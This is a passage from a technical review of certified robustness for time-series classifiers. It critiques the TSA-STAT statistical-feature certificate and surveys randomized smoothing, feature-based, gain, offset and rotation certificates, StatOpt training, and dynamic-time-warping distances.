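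All three formulas use δ where they should use the mean of the series, but δ limits the change in the mean. The watch's heart-rate series, 70, 72, 76, 78, has mean 74 and variance 10. For δ = 1, the first formula gives a maximum RMS of 11, although the unaltered series already has an RMS of 74.07. If every reading rose by 1, the RMS would be √(75² + 10) = 75.07.

For skewness, the proof differentiates G with respect to the mean μ while keeping the readings fixed, but the mean cannot change unless the readings do. If all the readings rise by the same amount, their distances from the mean stay the same, and so does the skewness. For the watch, the skewness is 0 before and after such a shift, while the formula gives a maximum of about 12,400. No series of four readings can have a skewness above 1.15, so this maximum would not exclude any possible value.

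The kurtosis formula relies on K always rising or always falling as μ increases, but K falls to a minimum and then rises. K is a sum of fourth powers, so it is large when μ is far below or far above the readings. For the watch, the minimum is at 74, the actual mean.

Even with the algebra corrected, the lemma would not establish a certificate. It bounds how large a feature can become when the mean changes by at most δ, whereas a certificate has to show that the label stays the same whenever the feature changes by less than some limit. The calculation also keeps the standard deviation fixed, so it gives no bound for that feature, which is in both of TSA-STAT's feature sets.

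Belkhouja and Doppa also want a guarantee for series whose feature changes add up to at most δ. The proof of Theorem 2 compares X only with copies in which whole channels have shifted, so it does not cover every series whose mean changes by at most δ. If it did, this guarantee would follow without Lemma 2, because the change in the mean cannot exceed the total change across features.

### The published figures

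Belkhouja and Doppa plot the share of test inputs that meet each value of δ. They describe the curves as accuracy under attack, but they compute the values with Algorithm 2 rather than by running attacks. The σ in these experiments is the diagonal entry of C, so it is a variance, and σ = 0.1 gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.32. They generate the rest of C at random.

On WISDM, with μ = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 1,000 draws, the paper reports that 83% of inputs are robust at δ = 0 and about 28% at δ = 1. It describes the other 17% at δ = 0 as vulnerable to attack. But δ = 0 allows no change in the mean, so the 83% measures accuracy, not robustness, and some or all of the 17% may be inputs that the model got wrong. The 83% does not depend on the formula for δ, so the missing inverse does not affect it.

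The published 28% depends on the formula, because with the inverse no input could have reached δ = 1 under the reported settings. The most one-sided vote that still uses the formula, 999 to 1, gives at most 0.47. That maximum assumes uncorrelated channels and one draw per channel, and no other matrix with 0.1 on its diagonal gives a higher value. A unanimous vote returns 0.01. The 28% therefore suggests that the code, like the article, lacks the inverse, unless it used different settings. The tighter direct analysis from randomised smoothing would not help much, since certifying δ = 1 would take more than 300 million unanimous draws.

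If the code follows the printed algorithm and the channels are uncorrelated, an input reaches δ = 1 when its top label gets about 75% of the votes. With one draw per channel, the corrected limit for such an input is 0.1. Allowing for sampling error reduces it to about 0.08, and measuring from X instead of X + μ further reduces it to about 0.07. With new noise at every step, the corrected limit is 0.007. This is smaller than the shift of 0.01, so the proof would not cover any region around X. An input with a unanimous vote would not count towards the 28%, however robust it was.

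These conversions would change with the random entries of C. For three channels with variance 0.1, the sum of all its entries can range from 0 to 0.9. Depending on the matrix, the same vote of 925 to 75 could therefore give a printed δ of 1.2 or an unbounded one. The article does not give the matrices used for its curves.

Belkhouja and Doppa also observe that the curves decline faster for larger σ, and conclude that the inputs are less stable under stronger noise. Stronger noise probably does make the votes less consistent, but the printed formula would make the curves decline faster even if the votes stayed the same, because quadrupling every entry of C halves the printed δ. The correct δ would double.

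A further experiment compares ordinary training with training on TSA-STAT's altered series and on data with added Gaussian noise. TSA-STAT training gave the highest curve on most datasets. On HAPT it raised the share of inputs by 20% at δ = 0 and by 10% at δ = 1. The error affects this comparison less than it affects the values of δ. If all three models used the same C, the missing inverse stretches their curves by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, except where votes are unanimous. If a model improved from 999 matching votes to 1,000 on some inputs, the δ of those inputs would fall to 0.01, and the model would look less robust on the plot.

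## Which altered signals does the statistical-feature certificate cover?

Belkhouja and Doppa claim that once Algorithm 2 has computed δ for a series X, the classifier F gives the same label to every series with similar channel means:

if ‖m(X′) − m(X)‖∞ ≤ δ, then F(X′) = F(X),

where m(X) lists the mean of each channel. Correcting the formula for δ doesn't rescue this claim, because Theorem 2 concerns only shifted copies of X, and most series with similar means are not shifted copies.

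### From a constant offset to any similar mean

Belkhouja and Doppa get from the theorem to the claim through three statements:

1. Adding a constant offset of at most δ to each channel does not change F's most frequent label under noise.
2. F gives that label to X + n for any noise n whose mean in each channel is at most δ.
3. F gives that label to any series whose channel means are within δ of X's.

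The statement about offsets is true once δ has the right formula. The statement about X + n does not follow from it, because a label can win the vote even if F gives some noisy copies a different label. In the earlier WISDM example, F labelled 925 noisy copies "walking" and 75 "jogging", and the printed formula gave δ = 2.1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, so the channel means of all 1,000 copies would almost certainly lie within 2.1 of X's. The 75 copies labelled "jogging", which come from the same sample that Algorithm 2 used to compute δ, therefore contradict the statement about X + n.

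The mistake may come from two meanings of "mean". In Theorem 2 it is the centre of the noise distribution, while in the claim it is the average of one series over time. If the noise changes at every step, a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 can produce any series, including one that turns a recording of walking into one of jogging. This rarely happens, which is enough for a majority vote but not for a guarantee about every series.

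Any change to a series is the sum of a constant offset for each channel and a remainder that averages 0 over time in each channel. A WISDM recording has 600 readings in total across three channels, so a change to it has three offsets and a remainder with 597 free values. The claim limits the offsets but not the remainder. If the noise is one random offset per channel, however, the proof only covers changes whose remainder is 0.

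Suppose, for example, that F outputs "rising" if the last reading is higher than the first, and "falling" otherwise. Adding the same constant to every reading never changes the answer, so a vote over random offsets is always unanimous. But reversing the watch's series from 70, 72, 76, 78 to 78, 76, 72, 70 keeps the mean the same and changes the answer to "falling".

### Series with the same mean

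An altered series can stay within a limit on the mean and still be far from the original. Adding 1,000 to the watch's first reading and subtracting 1,000 from its last gives 1070, 72, 76, −922, which still has a mean of 74. Any larger number could replace 1,000, so the set of series that the claim covers is unbounded.

The set also includes ordinary recordings from other classes. A phone's accelerometer measures gravity plus the phone's own acceleration. Over ten seconds, the phone's own acceleration averages to its change in velocity divided by ten seconds, which is close to 0 for someone walking steadily. Walking and standing still therefore produce nearly the same channel means if the phone stays at the same angle. A certificate for "walking" would cover standing still unless δ were smaller than the difference between those means.

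If the claim held with a positive δ for every series, F would have to give all series the same label. Series with equal means would share a label, so the label would depend only on the means. The label also could not change between sets of means that are very close together, and any set of means can be reached from any other in small steps.

Some datasets show the contradiction directly, because all of their series have the same mean. Six of the nine datasets in the TSA-STAT experiments (Chlorine Concentration, Synthetic Control, Cylinder-Bell-Funnel and the three Cricket sets) are in the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. Series in the archive are normally z-normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018).

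There are exceptions, so the datasets need checking. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports that the wider repository does not normalise series consistently. In the heartbeat dataset ECG200, a scaling error means that the sum of squared readings alone identifies the class perfectly. However, *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that the archive's first 85 datasets, which include the six in question, were all supplied z-normalised. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) had to normalise nine of its datasets, but these did not include Chlorine Concentration, Synthetic Control or Cylinder-Bell-Funnel.

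On a z-normalised dataset with one channel, a certificate for any series covers all the others, even with δ = 0. If the certificate were true as Belkhouja and Doppa state it, the classifier would have to give every series the same label. Every certificate for the dataset is therefore false if the classifier gives any two series different labels. On Synthetic Control, which has six equally large classes, a classifier that always gave the same label would be right about 17% of the time, but Dong and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers that were right on 99.7% of the test series.

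The Synthetic Control series may not all have a mean of exactly 0. Belkhouja and Doppa list them as having 30 steps, while Dong and colleagues give 60. If the list is correct and Belkhouja and Doppa cut each series in half, some halves would have a nonzero mean. The other five datasets have the same length in both studies.

The same problem affects heart monitoring, the application that Belkhouja and Doppa use to introduce their work. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* z-normalised individual heartbeats from a standard arrhythmia database and sorted them into one normal and seven abnormal classes. A method that compared the shapes of the beats classified 98.8% of them correctly. But z-normalisation gives every beat a mean of 0, so a certificate for a normal beat would also cover every abnormal one.

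### Series with the same readings in a different order

Limits on the other features would exclude the series 1070, 72, 76, −922, because its standard deviation is about 704 instead of 3.16. In general, limits on both the mean and the standard deviation keep the set of altered series bounded. On z-normalised data, however, every series has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a root mean square (RMS) of 1, so each of TSA-STAT's feature sets has only one feature that can differ between series, either skewness or kurtosis.

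None of the five features depends on the order of the readings. Each formula adds up a quantity over all time steps, and the order of addition doesn't matter. For example, reversing the series 1, 2, 3, 4 leaves all five unchanged:

| | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| RMS | 2.74 | 2.74 |
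| Average change per step | +1 | −1 |

Each of these two series is in the other's threat set even if every limit εᵢ is 0. Four different readings can be ordered in 24 ways, and 60 different readings in about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways. All orderings of the same readings have the same values for the five features.

Reordering often changes the true label. Synthetic Control imitates charts that factories use to monitor a machine, and the UCI KDD Archive's *Synthetic Control Chart Time Series* (1999) lists increasing and decreasing trends as separate classes. Alcock and Manolopoulos, in *Time-Series Similarity Queries Employing a Feature-Based Approach*, give the equations that generate them:

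- increasing: y(t) = 30 + noise + gt
- decreasing: y(t) = 30 + noise − gt

The slope g lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and t runs from 1 to 60. Reversing an increasing series replaces t with 61 − t, which gives

y(61 − t) = 30 + 61g + noise − gt.

The equation for a reversed increasing series differs from the decreasing equation only by the constant 61g, which z-normalisation removes. If the noise is independent at each step, the reversed series is exactly as likely under the decreasing equation as the original is under the increasing one. After z-normalisation, every increasing series therefore has a decreasing counterpart with the same five features. A classifier that labels both correctly gives two different answers within the threat set, so no valid certificate can cover that set. The upward and downward shifts, two more of the six classes, match in the same way.

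In the original, unnormalised data, the mean helps separate the trends. With g = 0.4, an increasing series has a mean of about 42 and a decreasing one about 18. Even so, Alcock and Manolopoulos found that these features alone measure similarity poorly. For each of 600 series, they searched the rest for members of the same class. Their score is the number of correct matches minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of possible correct matches, so a perfect search scores 1.

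| Basis for comparing series | Score |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between the series | 0.371 |
| Mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis | 0.371 |
| Mean, standard deviation, kurtosis | 0.422 |
| All four features, plus the same four for differences between readings 7 steps apart | 0.473 |

The four features that ignore order did no better than Euclidean distance, which TSA-STAT was meant to improve on. Adding features that depend on order gave the best score. The most important of these was the average difference between readings 7 steps apart, which tends to be positive for rising trends and negative for falling ones. The other three difference features scored 0 without it.

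In a related experiment, *Feature-based Classification of Time-series Data* gave all eight features to a small neural network, which classified up to 97% of similar series correctly. A network given the series itself reached 98.6%. Statistical features can therefore classify this kind of data well, but half of the features in that experiment depended on the order of the values, whereas none of TSA-STAT's features do.

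### The label of the base classifier

The claim is also stated for the base classifier F, while the proof is for the smoothed classifier. The two classifiers' predictions can differ even when the only change to the signal is a constant offset.

Suppose F monitors one channel and outputs "fault" if the channel's mean lies between 0.19 and 0.21, and "normal" otherwise. The series X has a mean of 0, and each noisy copy adds one random offset with a standard deviation of 0.32 to the whole channel. F labels about 98% of the copies "normal", so even with the corrected formula the certificate covers all offsets up to a limit above 0.5. Raising every reading in X by 0.2 makes F output "fault", but the smoothed classifier still outputs "normal", as the proof guarantees.

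### A guarantee against sensor offset

The most favourable reading of Theorem 2 is as a guarantee against sensor offset, a common fault in which a badly calibrated sensor reads too high or too low by a constant amount. A correct version applies to a smoothed classifier g that adds one random number to each channel, the same at every time step. These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and an invertible covariance matrix C. Suppose sampling around X shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the top label has a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then, with the same confidence,

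g(X + d) = g(X) for every offset d with d′C⁻¹d < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

Here X + d means adding dᵢ to every reading in channel i. The formula uses the direct analysis from randomised smoothing instead of Rényi divergence.

Suppose a WISDM recording X has independent noise of variance 0.1 added to each of its three channels. If the classifier labels 925 of 1,000 noisy copies "walking", the lower bound p is about 0.895, and Φ⁻¹(0.895) = 1.25. The guarantee then holds if the length of d is below √0.1 × 1.25 = 0.40. This covers an offset of up to 0.40 in a single channel, or up to 0.23 in all three at once.

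The next table compares this guarantee with the original claim for δ = 0.2, when only one channel changes.

| Change to one channel of 200 steps | Change in its mean | In the claim? | In the corrected guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading rises by 0.2 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Every reading rises by 0.3 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Readings rise by 0.2 from step 101 onwards | 0.1 | yes | no |
| A drift grows steadily from 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | yes | no |
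| One reading rises by 20 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| The readings appear in reverse order | 0 | yes | no |

A sensor that slowly drifts during the recording is therefore outside the guarantee, as is one that suddenly loses its calibration halfway through.

Drawing new noise at every time step would give an ordinary l2 certificate instead. With the same vote, that certificate would cover every change with an l2 length below 0.40, including drifts and spikes. However, it would cover a constant offset in one channel only up to 0.40/√200 = 0.028. The vote may also differ between the two kinds of noise, since one random offset per channel leaves the shape of the series intact.

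Belkhouja and Doppa present their certificate as one for TSA-STAT and defend it with their general argument against l2 limits. But the guarantee covers only a constant offset in each channel, so it applies to very few of the series that TSA-STAT's attack can produce. Dong and colleagues describe TSA-STAT as a way of obtaining robustness outside the usual distance limits. They criticise it and two forecasting studies for not testing smoothing thoroughly on different types of classifier, but do not discuss the gap between what its theorem proves and what Belkhouja and Doppa claim.

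### When an offset guarantee is useful

Ordinary l2 certificates already cover small offsets. The table shows average radii divided by √T, using the radii that Dong and colleagues report for a convolutional network with σ = 0.4 and no masks.

| Dataset | Steps | Average l2 radius | Equivalent constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 166 | 0.243 | 0.019 |
| Synthetic Control | 60 | 0.902 | 0.12 |
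| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel | 128 | 0.979 | 0.087 |
| CricketX | 300 | 0.814 | 0.047 |

These series have a standard deviation of 1, so the offsets are between about 2% and 12% of it.

For such datasets, though, z-normalisation already removes any constant offset that a faulty sensor adds, however large, because it subtracts the mean. No certificate is needed for that fault. Dau and colleagues defend normalisation partly for this reason. Their example is GunPoint, a dataset that tracks an actor's hand on video. In a second recording session, the actor might stand closer to the camera or wear higher heels, which would change the raw values but not the movement.

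An offset guarantee is more useful when a signal's level carries information that normalisation would remove. In a phone's accelerometer data, for example, the mean of each axis depends on the phone's angle to gravity, which can help distinguish sitting from standing. A classifier that uses these means could give a wrong answer if the sensor were badly calibrated, and the corrected guarantee would give a range of calibration error within which its answer would not change.

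## How could a guarantee over statistical features be made to hold?

If a classifier takes only statistical features as input, the claim that every series with similar features gets the same label becomes true. Another option is to keep the existing classifier and certify a narrower family of changes, such as errors in a sensor's gain and offset. A third is to give up the proof and use the features to generate training data.

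### A classifier that reads only the features

Suppose F first computes a list of features S(X) and then applies a second classifier h to that list, so that F(X) = h(S(X)). Suppose also that h has a certificate around S(X), which proves that its answer stays the same if each feature i changes by at most εᵢ. Let X′ be any series whose features are within these limits of X's. Then

F(X′) = h(S(X′)) = h(S(X)) = F(X).

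The middle step uses the certificate for h, and the other two use the definition of F. This argument is a pull-back, which turns a region of feature space into the set of all series whose features lie in that region. It covers every series that TSA-STAT's limits allow, however far that series is from X. The argument also applies to F itself, so F doesn't need noise or voting.

For example, suppose a watch outputs "high" if the mean heart rate plus twice its standard deviation exceeds 75. The series 70, 72, 76, 78 has a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so its score is 80.3. If each feature changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most 3ε, so the output stays "high" for any ε up to 1.77. The guarantee also covers the same readings in any order.

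Many activity monitors already have this structure. Belkhouja describes systems that compute hand-designed features from each window of sensor data and pass them to a decision tree. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so each of its end points, or leaves, corresponds to a box in feature space. The limits εᵢ also describe a box. Verifying a single tree exactly only requires finding all the leaves whose boxes overlap that box and checking that they give the same label.

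An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. Adding each tree's lowest possible score gives a valid lower bound on the total, but the trees may not reach those scores on the same input. Suppose one tree adds 3 when the mean is above 74 and −1 otherwise, while another does the reverse. The total is always 2, but the lowest scores add up to −2. An exact method has to check combinations of leaves, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

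The box may also contain combinations of features that no series has, such as a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a root mean square (RMS) of 2. Any certificate for the box is still valid, but h may fail to get one because of an input that could never occur.

### What the features leave out

Such a classifier can't separate series that share their features. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) trained a linear classifier on only the mean and standard deviation for each of 128 time-series problems, and it beat chance on 69 of them. Adding 22 features, many of which describe how the series changes over time, raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points.

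On 45 of the 124 problems where Henderson and colleagues could compare the two sets, though, the extra features made no statistically significant difference. In brain scans of 166 people, the mean and standard deviation of activity in each region identified schizophrenia with a balanced accuracy of 67.5%, and adding the 22 features lowered this to 63.6%. So for some tasks, a classifier restricted to simple features loses no accuracy. But Henderson and colleagues warn that the mean and standard deviation depend heavily on how the sensor is calibrated.

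The pull-back works for any features, including ones that depend on order. In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, one software library reached 65.7% accuracy on Synthetic Control, compared with an average of 98.1% for the other feature sets. The library measured how well a straight line fits each series but not the line's slope, so its features did not distinguish rising series from falling ones. On another dataset, whose classes differ in the order of upward and downward steps, it scored 55.1%, compared with an average of 87.8% for the others. The slope helped there too, as did measures of time-reversal asymmetry such as the average of (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)³. For the watch's series, the slope is 2.8 beats per step and the average cubed difference is 26.7, and both change sign when the series is reversed.

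Each added feature lets h separate more series but also shrinks the threat set. The largest library in the comparison, tsfresh, includes enough Fourier coefficients to reconstruct any series up to 199 steps long. Tight limits on all of these coefficients would allow only series close to X, much as an l2 limit does.

### From feature limits to l2 distance

A certificate for the mean and standard deviation also gives an l2 radius. Suppose a change δ to one channel has l2 norm r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of its T values is at most r√T in absolute value, so the mean moves by at most r/√T. The standard deviation is the l2 norm of the mean-subtracted series divided by √T. Subtracting the mean from δ cannot increase its norm, so the standard deviation also moves by at most r/√T, as does the RMS.

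A limit of 0.1 on each feature therefore covers every l2 change up to 1.0 when T = 100 and up to 2.0 when T = 400.

An l2 certificate guarantees much less about features. Two series of 100 steps with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 can be 20 apart in l2 distance, because one can be the mirror image of the other around the mean. An l2 radius would have to be at least 20 to cover every such pair.

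Skewness and kurtosis have no such limit when the standard deviation is near zero. If a series has 100 readings, all 0 except for one reading of η, its skewness is 9.8 for any positive η, and −9.8 if the reading is −η instead. The two series are only 2η apart, so an arbitrarily small change can move the skewness by almost 20. If the standard deviation changes from σ to σ′, the skewness moves by at most 6r/(σ + σ′). For a z-normalised series of 100 steps and r = 0.1, this limit is about 0.3. A classifier that uses skewness therefore needs a minimum standard deviation, or a separate rule for nearly flat signals.

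### Adding noise to the features

If h is too large to verify directly, a certifier can smooth it by adding noise to the feature list. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied this to language models that read a network connection's features as text, such as packet counts and statistics on the delays between packets, and classify the connection as normal or as a type of attack. Attackers control the packets they send but not the server's replies, so Li added noise only to features that an attacker can set directly. These were 14 of 25 features in one dataset and 25 of 82 in another.

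The guarantee then covers any change to the controllable features with an l2 norm below the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), provided that all the other features stay fixed. Li aimed to certify against an attacker who can move each controllable feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, which is an l2 distance of up to 0.19 in the first dataset and 0.25 in the second. At those radii, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100%, depending on the dataset and model.

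Choosing the right features mattered less than it first seemed. For one model, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 76% with noise on the controllable features and 4% with noise on all of them, but that model had trained with noise on the controllable features. When Li trained a comparison model with noise on every feature, the gap on this dataset fell to between 4 and 19 percentage points. Noise on a random selection of features did about as well as noise on the controllable ones. On a third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 10% until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies, which raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

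With σ = 0.25 and 200 draws, the certificate covers no attack that flips an on/off feature, because a flip moves the feature by 1 and the certified radius cannot exceed 0.46. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for continuous and discrete inputs. This could also suit sensor recordings in which some channels only record whether a machine is on or off.

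The requirement that all other features stay fixed is harder to meet in a time series, because changing one reading usually changes the mean, standard deviation and slope together. The approach works better for whole channels. If an attacker can alter the readings from only one of three sensors, adding noise to those readings gives an l2 certificate for that sensor, and the classifier still receives clean readings from the other two.

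In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues instead randomise the packets themselves, using noise that reflects how an attacker might pad packets, delay them or insert dummy ones. They tested the method on six traffic-analysis models and two datasets. A stream of packets is a time series, and its features change with the packets, so nobody has to assume that some features stay fixed. For sensor data, the noise would have to imitate the changes expected in that signal.

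### Noisy features that no series could have

Noise can produce impossible feature lists, for example with a negative standard deviation. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding these lists and counting votes among the rest can produce a false certificate. If a filter discards nine draws out of ten and a label gets 90% of the remaining votes, that label has only 9% of all draws. The smoothing proof limits how quickly a label's share of all draws can change, but its share of the remaining draws also depends on how many the filter keeps, which changes with the input.

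In their simplest example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the filter keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1. The classifier outputs the sign. At −0.1, 57.6% of the surviving values are negative, which would give a radius of 0.19 under the usual formula. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using each label's share of all draws, 18.4% and 13.6%, gives the correct radius:

½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1.

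The error also occurs in practice. Khilji and colleagues examined an image classifier that counted only confident predictions. For 12 of 128 photographs, they found that the label changed within the radius calculated from those predictions.

The usual formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex region, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For TSA-STAT's features, the standard deviation is at least 0 and the kurtosis is at least skewness² − 2. Both rules describe convex regions, so a certifier can safely discard draws that break either one. The RMS needs different treatment because independent noise would almost never satisfy RMS² = μ² + σ². The simplest solution is to add noise to the mean and standard deviation and calculate the RMS from the noisy values. Any fixed calculation after the noise is safe because it counts as part of h.

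A radius in feature space still has to be converted into a radius for the series. Khilji and colleagues point out that this requires a verified bound on how much a change in the series can change the features. The mean and standard deviation each change by at most r/√T, but bounding the change in features learned by a neural network may be as hard as verifying the network.

### Certifying gain, offset and rotation

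A classifier can use the whole series and still have a guarantee against a family of changes with only a few parameters. The offset guarantee is the simplest case. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for images, which applies the transformation with random parameters and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions, for example on copies of a photograph with different brightness and contrast.

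The method works most directly when two transformations in a row amount to one transformation of the same kind. TSS writes a change of contrast and brightness as e^k(x + b). For a sensor, e^k would be the gain and e^k·b the offset. Applying (k, b) and then (k′, b′) gives

e^k′(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

Suppose an attacker chooses k and b, and the smoothed classifier then draws k′ and b′ from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ and τ. The combined parameters are centred on (k, b), but the noise in the second one now has standard deviation e^(−k)τ. TSS therefore needs two steps. It first calculates how many votes the leading class could lose because the noise has become wider or narrower, which lowers its guaranteed share from p to p̃. It then applies the usual argument for a shifted Gaussian. If all other votes count for one rival, the answer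 is safe when

(k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))² < (Φ⁻¹(p̃))².

For example, take a one-channel signal with σ = 0.1, τ = 0.3 and p = 0.925. The condition gives these limits:

| Gain | Largest certified offset |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 1.10 | 0.30 |

The limit shrinks as the gain moves away from 1 in either direction, so an offset of up to 0.19 is safe for every gain between 0.9 and 1.1.

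This comes close to the guarantee that Belkhouja and Doppa wanted. For any new mean and any positive standard deviation, exactly one combination of gain and offset gives the series those values. The certificate therefore covers every mean and standard deviation in a region around X's, but only for series with the same shape as X, and so the same skewness and kurtosis.

Li and colleagues tested TSS on 500 ImageNet photographs with contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%. Its certified accuracy was 61.4%, while attacks of this kind reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.4% to 0%. For sensor data, the formula fails if a higher gain pushes readings past the sensor's maximum and the sensor clips them. Like the offset guarantee, the certificate is useful only for signals that are not z-normalised.

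Rotation is easier to certify for an accelerometer than for an image. Turning a picture requires interpolation between pixels, so two turns of 15° don't give exactly the same picture as one of 30°. Turning an accelerometer about a known axis by an angle θ changes the readings x and y on the other two axes to

x cos θ − y sin θ and x sin θ + y cos θ.

The angles of two turns about the same axis add exactly, so the usual formula applies to the angle. With random turns of standard deviation 30° and p = 0.925, the certified angle is 30° × 1.44 = 43°. If the random angle is uniform over the full circle, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer however the device has turned about that axis, but it can no longer use the angle to tell activities apart.

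To certify image rotation, TSS computes an ordinary l2 certificate at each angle in a grid and proves that every angle in between gives a picture inside one of the certified balls. The same method works for sensor errors. In a channel of 200 steps with an RMS of 1, a change of 0.025 in the gain moves the series by 0.025 × √200 = 0.35. If the copies with gains of 0.925, 0.975, 1.025 and 1.075 all get the same label with an l2 radius of 0.4, every gain from 0.9 to 1.1 is certified to give that label. The radius also leaves room for a further change of any shape with an l2 length up to 0.04. Three such certificates would cover a drift that grows steadily from 0 to any value up to 0.2, which the offset guarantee does not cover. The error probabilities of the separate certificates add up.

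### Features as a source of training data

Hussein, Belkhouja and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Machine Learning for Wearable Activity Monitoring*, took this approach with StatOpt. In the version that Belkhouja describes, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original recordings.
2. For each recording X, choose a group of channels, a random change p to those channels and a random wrong label.
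3. Adjust p by gradient descent so that the classifier moves towards the wrong label while skewness, kurtosis and total acceleration stay close to their original values.
4. Stop when the feature changes add up to less than 0.01, or after 1,000 steps.
5. Add X + p to the training data with X's original label, and train a new classifier on the enlarged set.

Belkhouja tested it on WISDM and on w-HAR, a dataset of eight activities that 22 people performed while wearing an accelerometer and a stretch sensor. The comparison method corrects the data while the device is in use, after the wearer stands still and walks for a few seconds. The table gives accuracy after the device turned by 180°.

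| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary training | Correction during use | StatOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-HAR, decision tree | 29% | 72% | 82% |
| w-HAR, random forest | 11% | 83% | 95% |
| WISDM, decision tree | 33% | 70% | 75% |
| WISDM, random forest | 36% | 75% | 85% |

StatOpt also raised a neural network's accuracy from 78% to 89% when the accelerometer took 125 readings per second instead of 250. It adds no work on the device, whereas the correction steps use 58% more energy per classification, on top of the initial calibration. Training on examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack did not restore accuracy after rotation, so StatOpt's gain does not come simply from training on more altered data.

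It is less clear that the choice of features explains the gain. Turning an accelerometer by 180° about one axis reverses the sign of every reading on the other two axes, and so the sign of their skewness, but preserves kurtosis and total acceleration. If a channel's skewness is far from 0, StatOpt's penalty therefore discourages the change that such a turn produces. Belkhouja reports that the differences in all three features centre on zero in the disturbed data, but did not test StatOpt without the skewness penalty.

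The theorem that accompanies StatOpt doesn't cover these disturbances. It states that

E = α_μ · ‖μ(p)‖²_max,

where E is the smallest Rényi divergence at which the classifier is still reliable, ‖μ(p)‖_max is the largest mean disturbance in any channel, and α_μ is an unspecified constant. This limits the mean of the disturbance, which is not among the three features that StatOpt preserves. Belkhouja converts it into limits for skewness, kurtosis and total acceleration with formulas like those in TSA-STAT's Lemma 2, so they have the same faults. The argument also relies on Gaussian noise, so at best it protects a smoothed classifier against a constant offset, while a 180° turn changes a reading of x to −x.

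An l2 certificate would not help either, because a radius large enough to cover a rotation of the device can also include recordings of other activities. In Belkhouja's figures for WISDM, turning the device by 210° moved walking recordings at least 9.57 from the originals in l2 distance, while the nearest recording of another activity was only 3.91 away. Smoothing over random rotations avoids this problem because its guarantee depends on the angle, not on l2 distance.

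## Can a guarantee cover shifts and stretches in time?

If a recording starts late, or the person wearing the sensor walks a little faster, the same pattern appears at different time steps. The l2 distance only compares readings at the same step, so even a tiny delay can make the distance large. Suppose a series is 0 except for one spike of height 1. Moving the spike by either one step or fifty gives an l2 distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets a reading match earlier or later readings in the other series, so the DTW distance is 0 in both cases.

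Liu and colleagues published the first certificate for anomaly detectors that uses DTW distance. The idea is sound, but the printed formula gives radii that are too large. Even with the correct formula, the certificate protects only series that an l2 certificate already covers.

### Matching readings across time

DTW compares two series x and x′ through an alignment, a list of pairs (i, j) that match reading i of x with reading j of x′. The list starts with the two first readings and ends with the two last. From one pair to the next, i and j each stay the same or rise by 1, and at least one of them rises. The distance is

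DTW(x, x′) = the smallest value, over all alignments, of √(Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)²).

A table finds the best alignment without trying them all. Cell (i, j) holds the lowest cost of aligning the first i readings of x with the first j readings of x′:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² + min(C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)).

For the watch that starts one minute late, x is 70, 72, 76, 78 and x′ is 70, 70, 72, 76:

| x \ x′ | 70 | 70 | 72 | 76 |
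|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 72 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 76 | 40 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 78 | 104 | 104 | 52 | 4 |

The last cell is 4, so the DTW distance is √4 = 2, compared with an l2 distance of 4.9. The best alignment matches the first 70 with both 70s, then 72 with 72 and 76 with 76. The final 78 has no counterpart, so the alignment pairs it with 76 too, and their difference of 2 is the whole distance.

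Users often set a window w, so that DTW only matches readings at most w steps apart. Without a window, the spike could move almost anywhere without adding to the DTW distance. Such shifts sometimes matter. For example, if a heart signal is flat between beats, lengthening one pause and shortening the next can leave the DTW distance at zero, even though the monitor may need to detect that irregular rhythm.

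### Attacks and training based on warping

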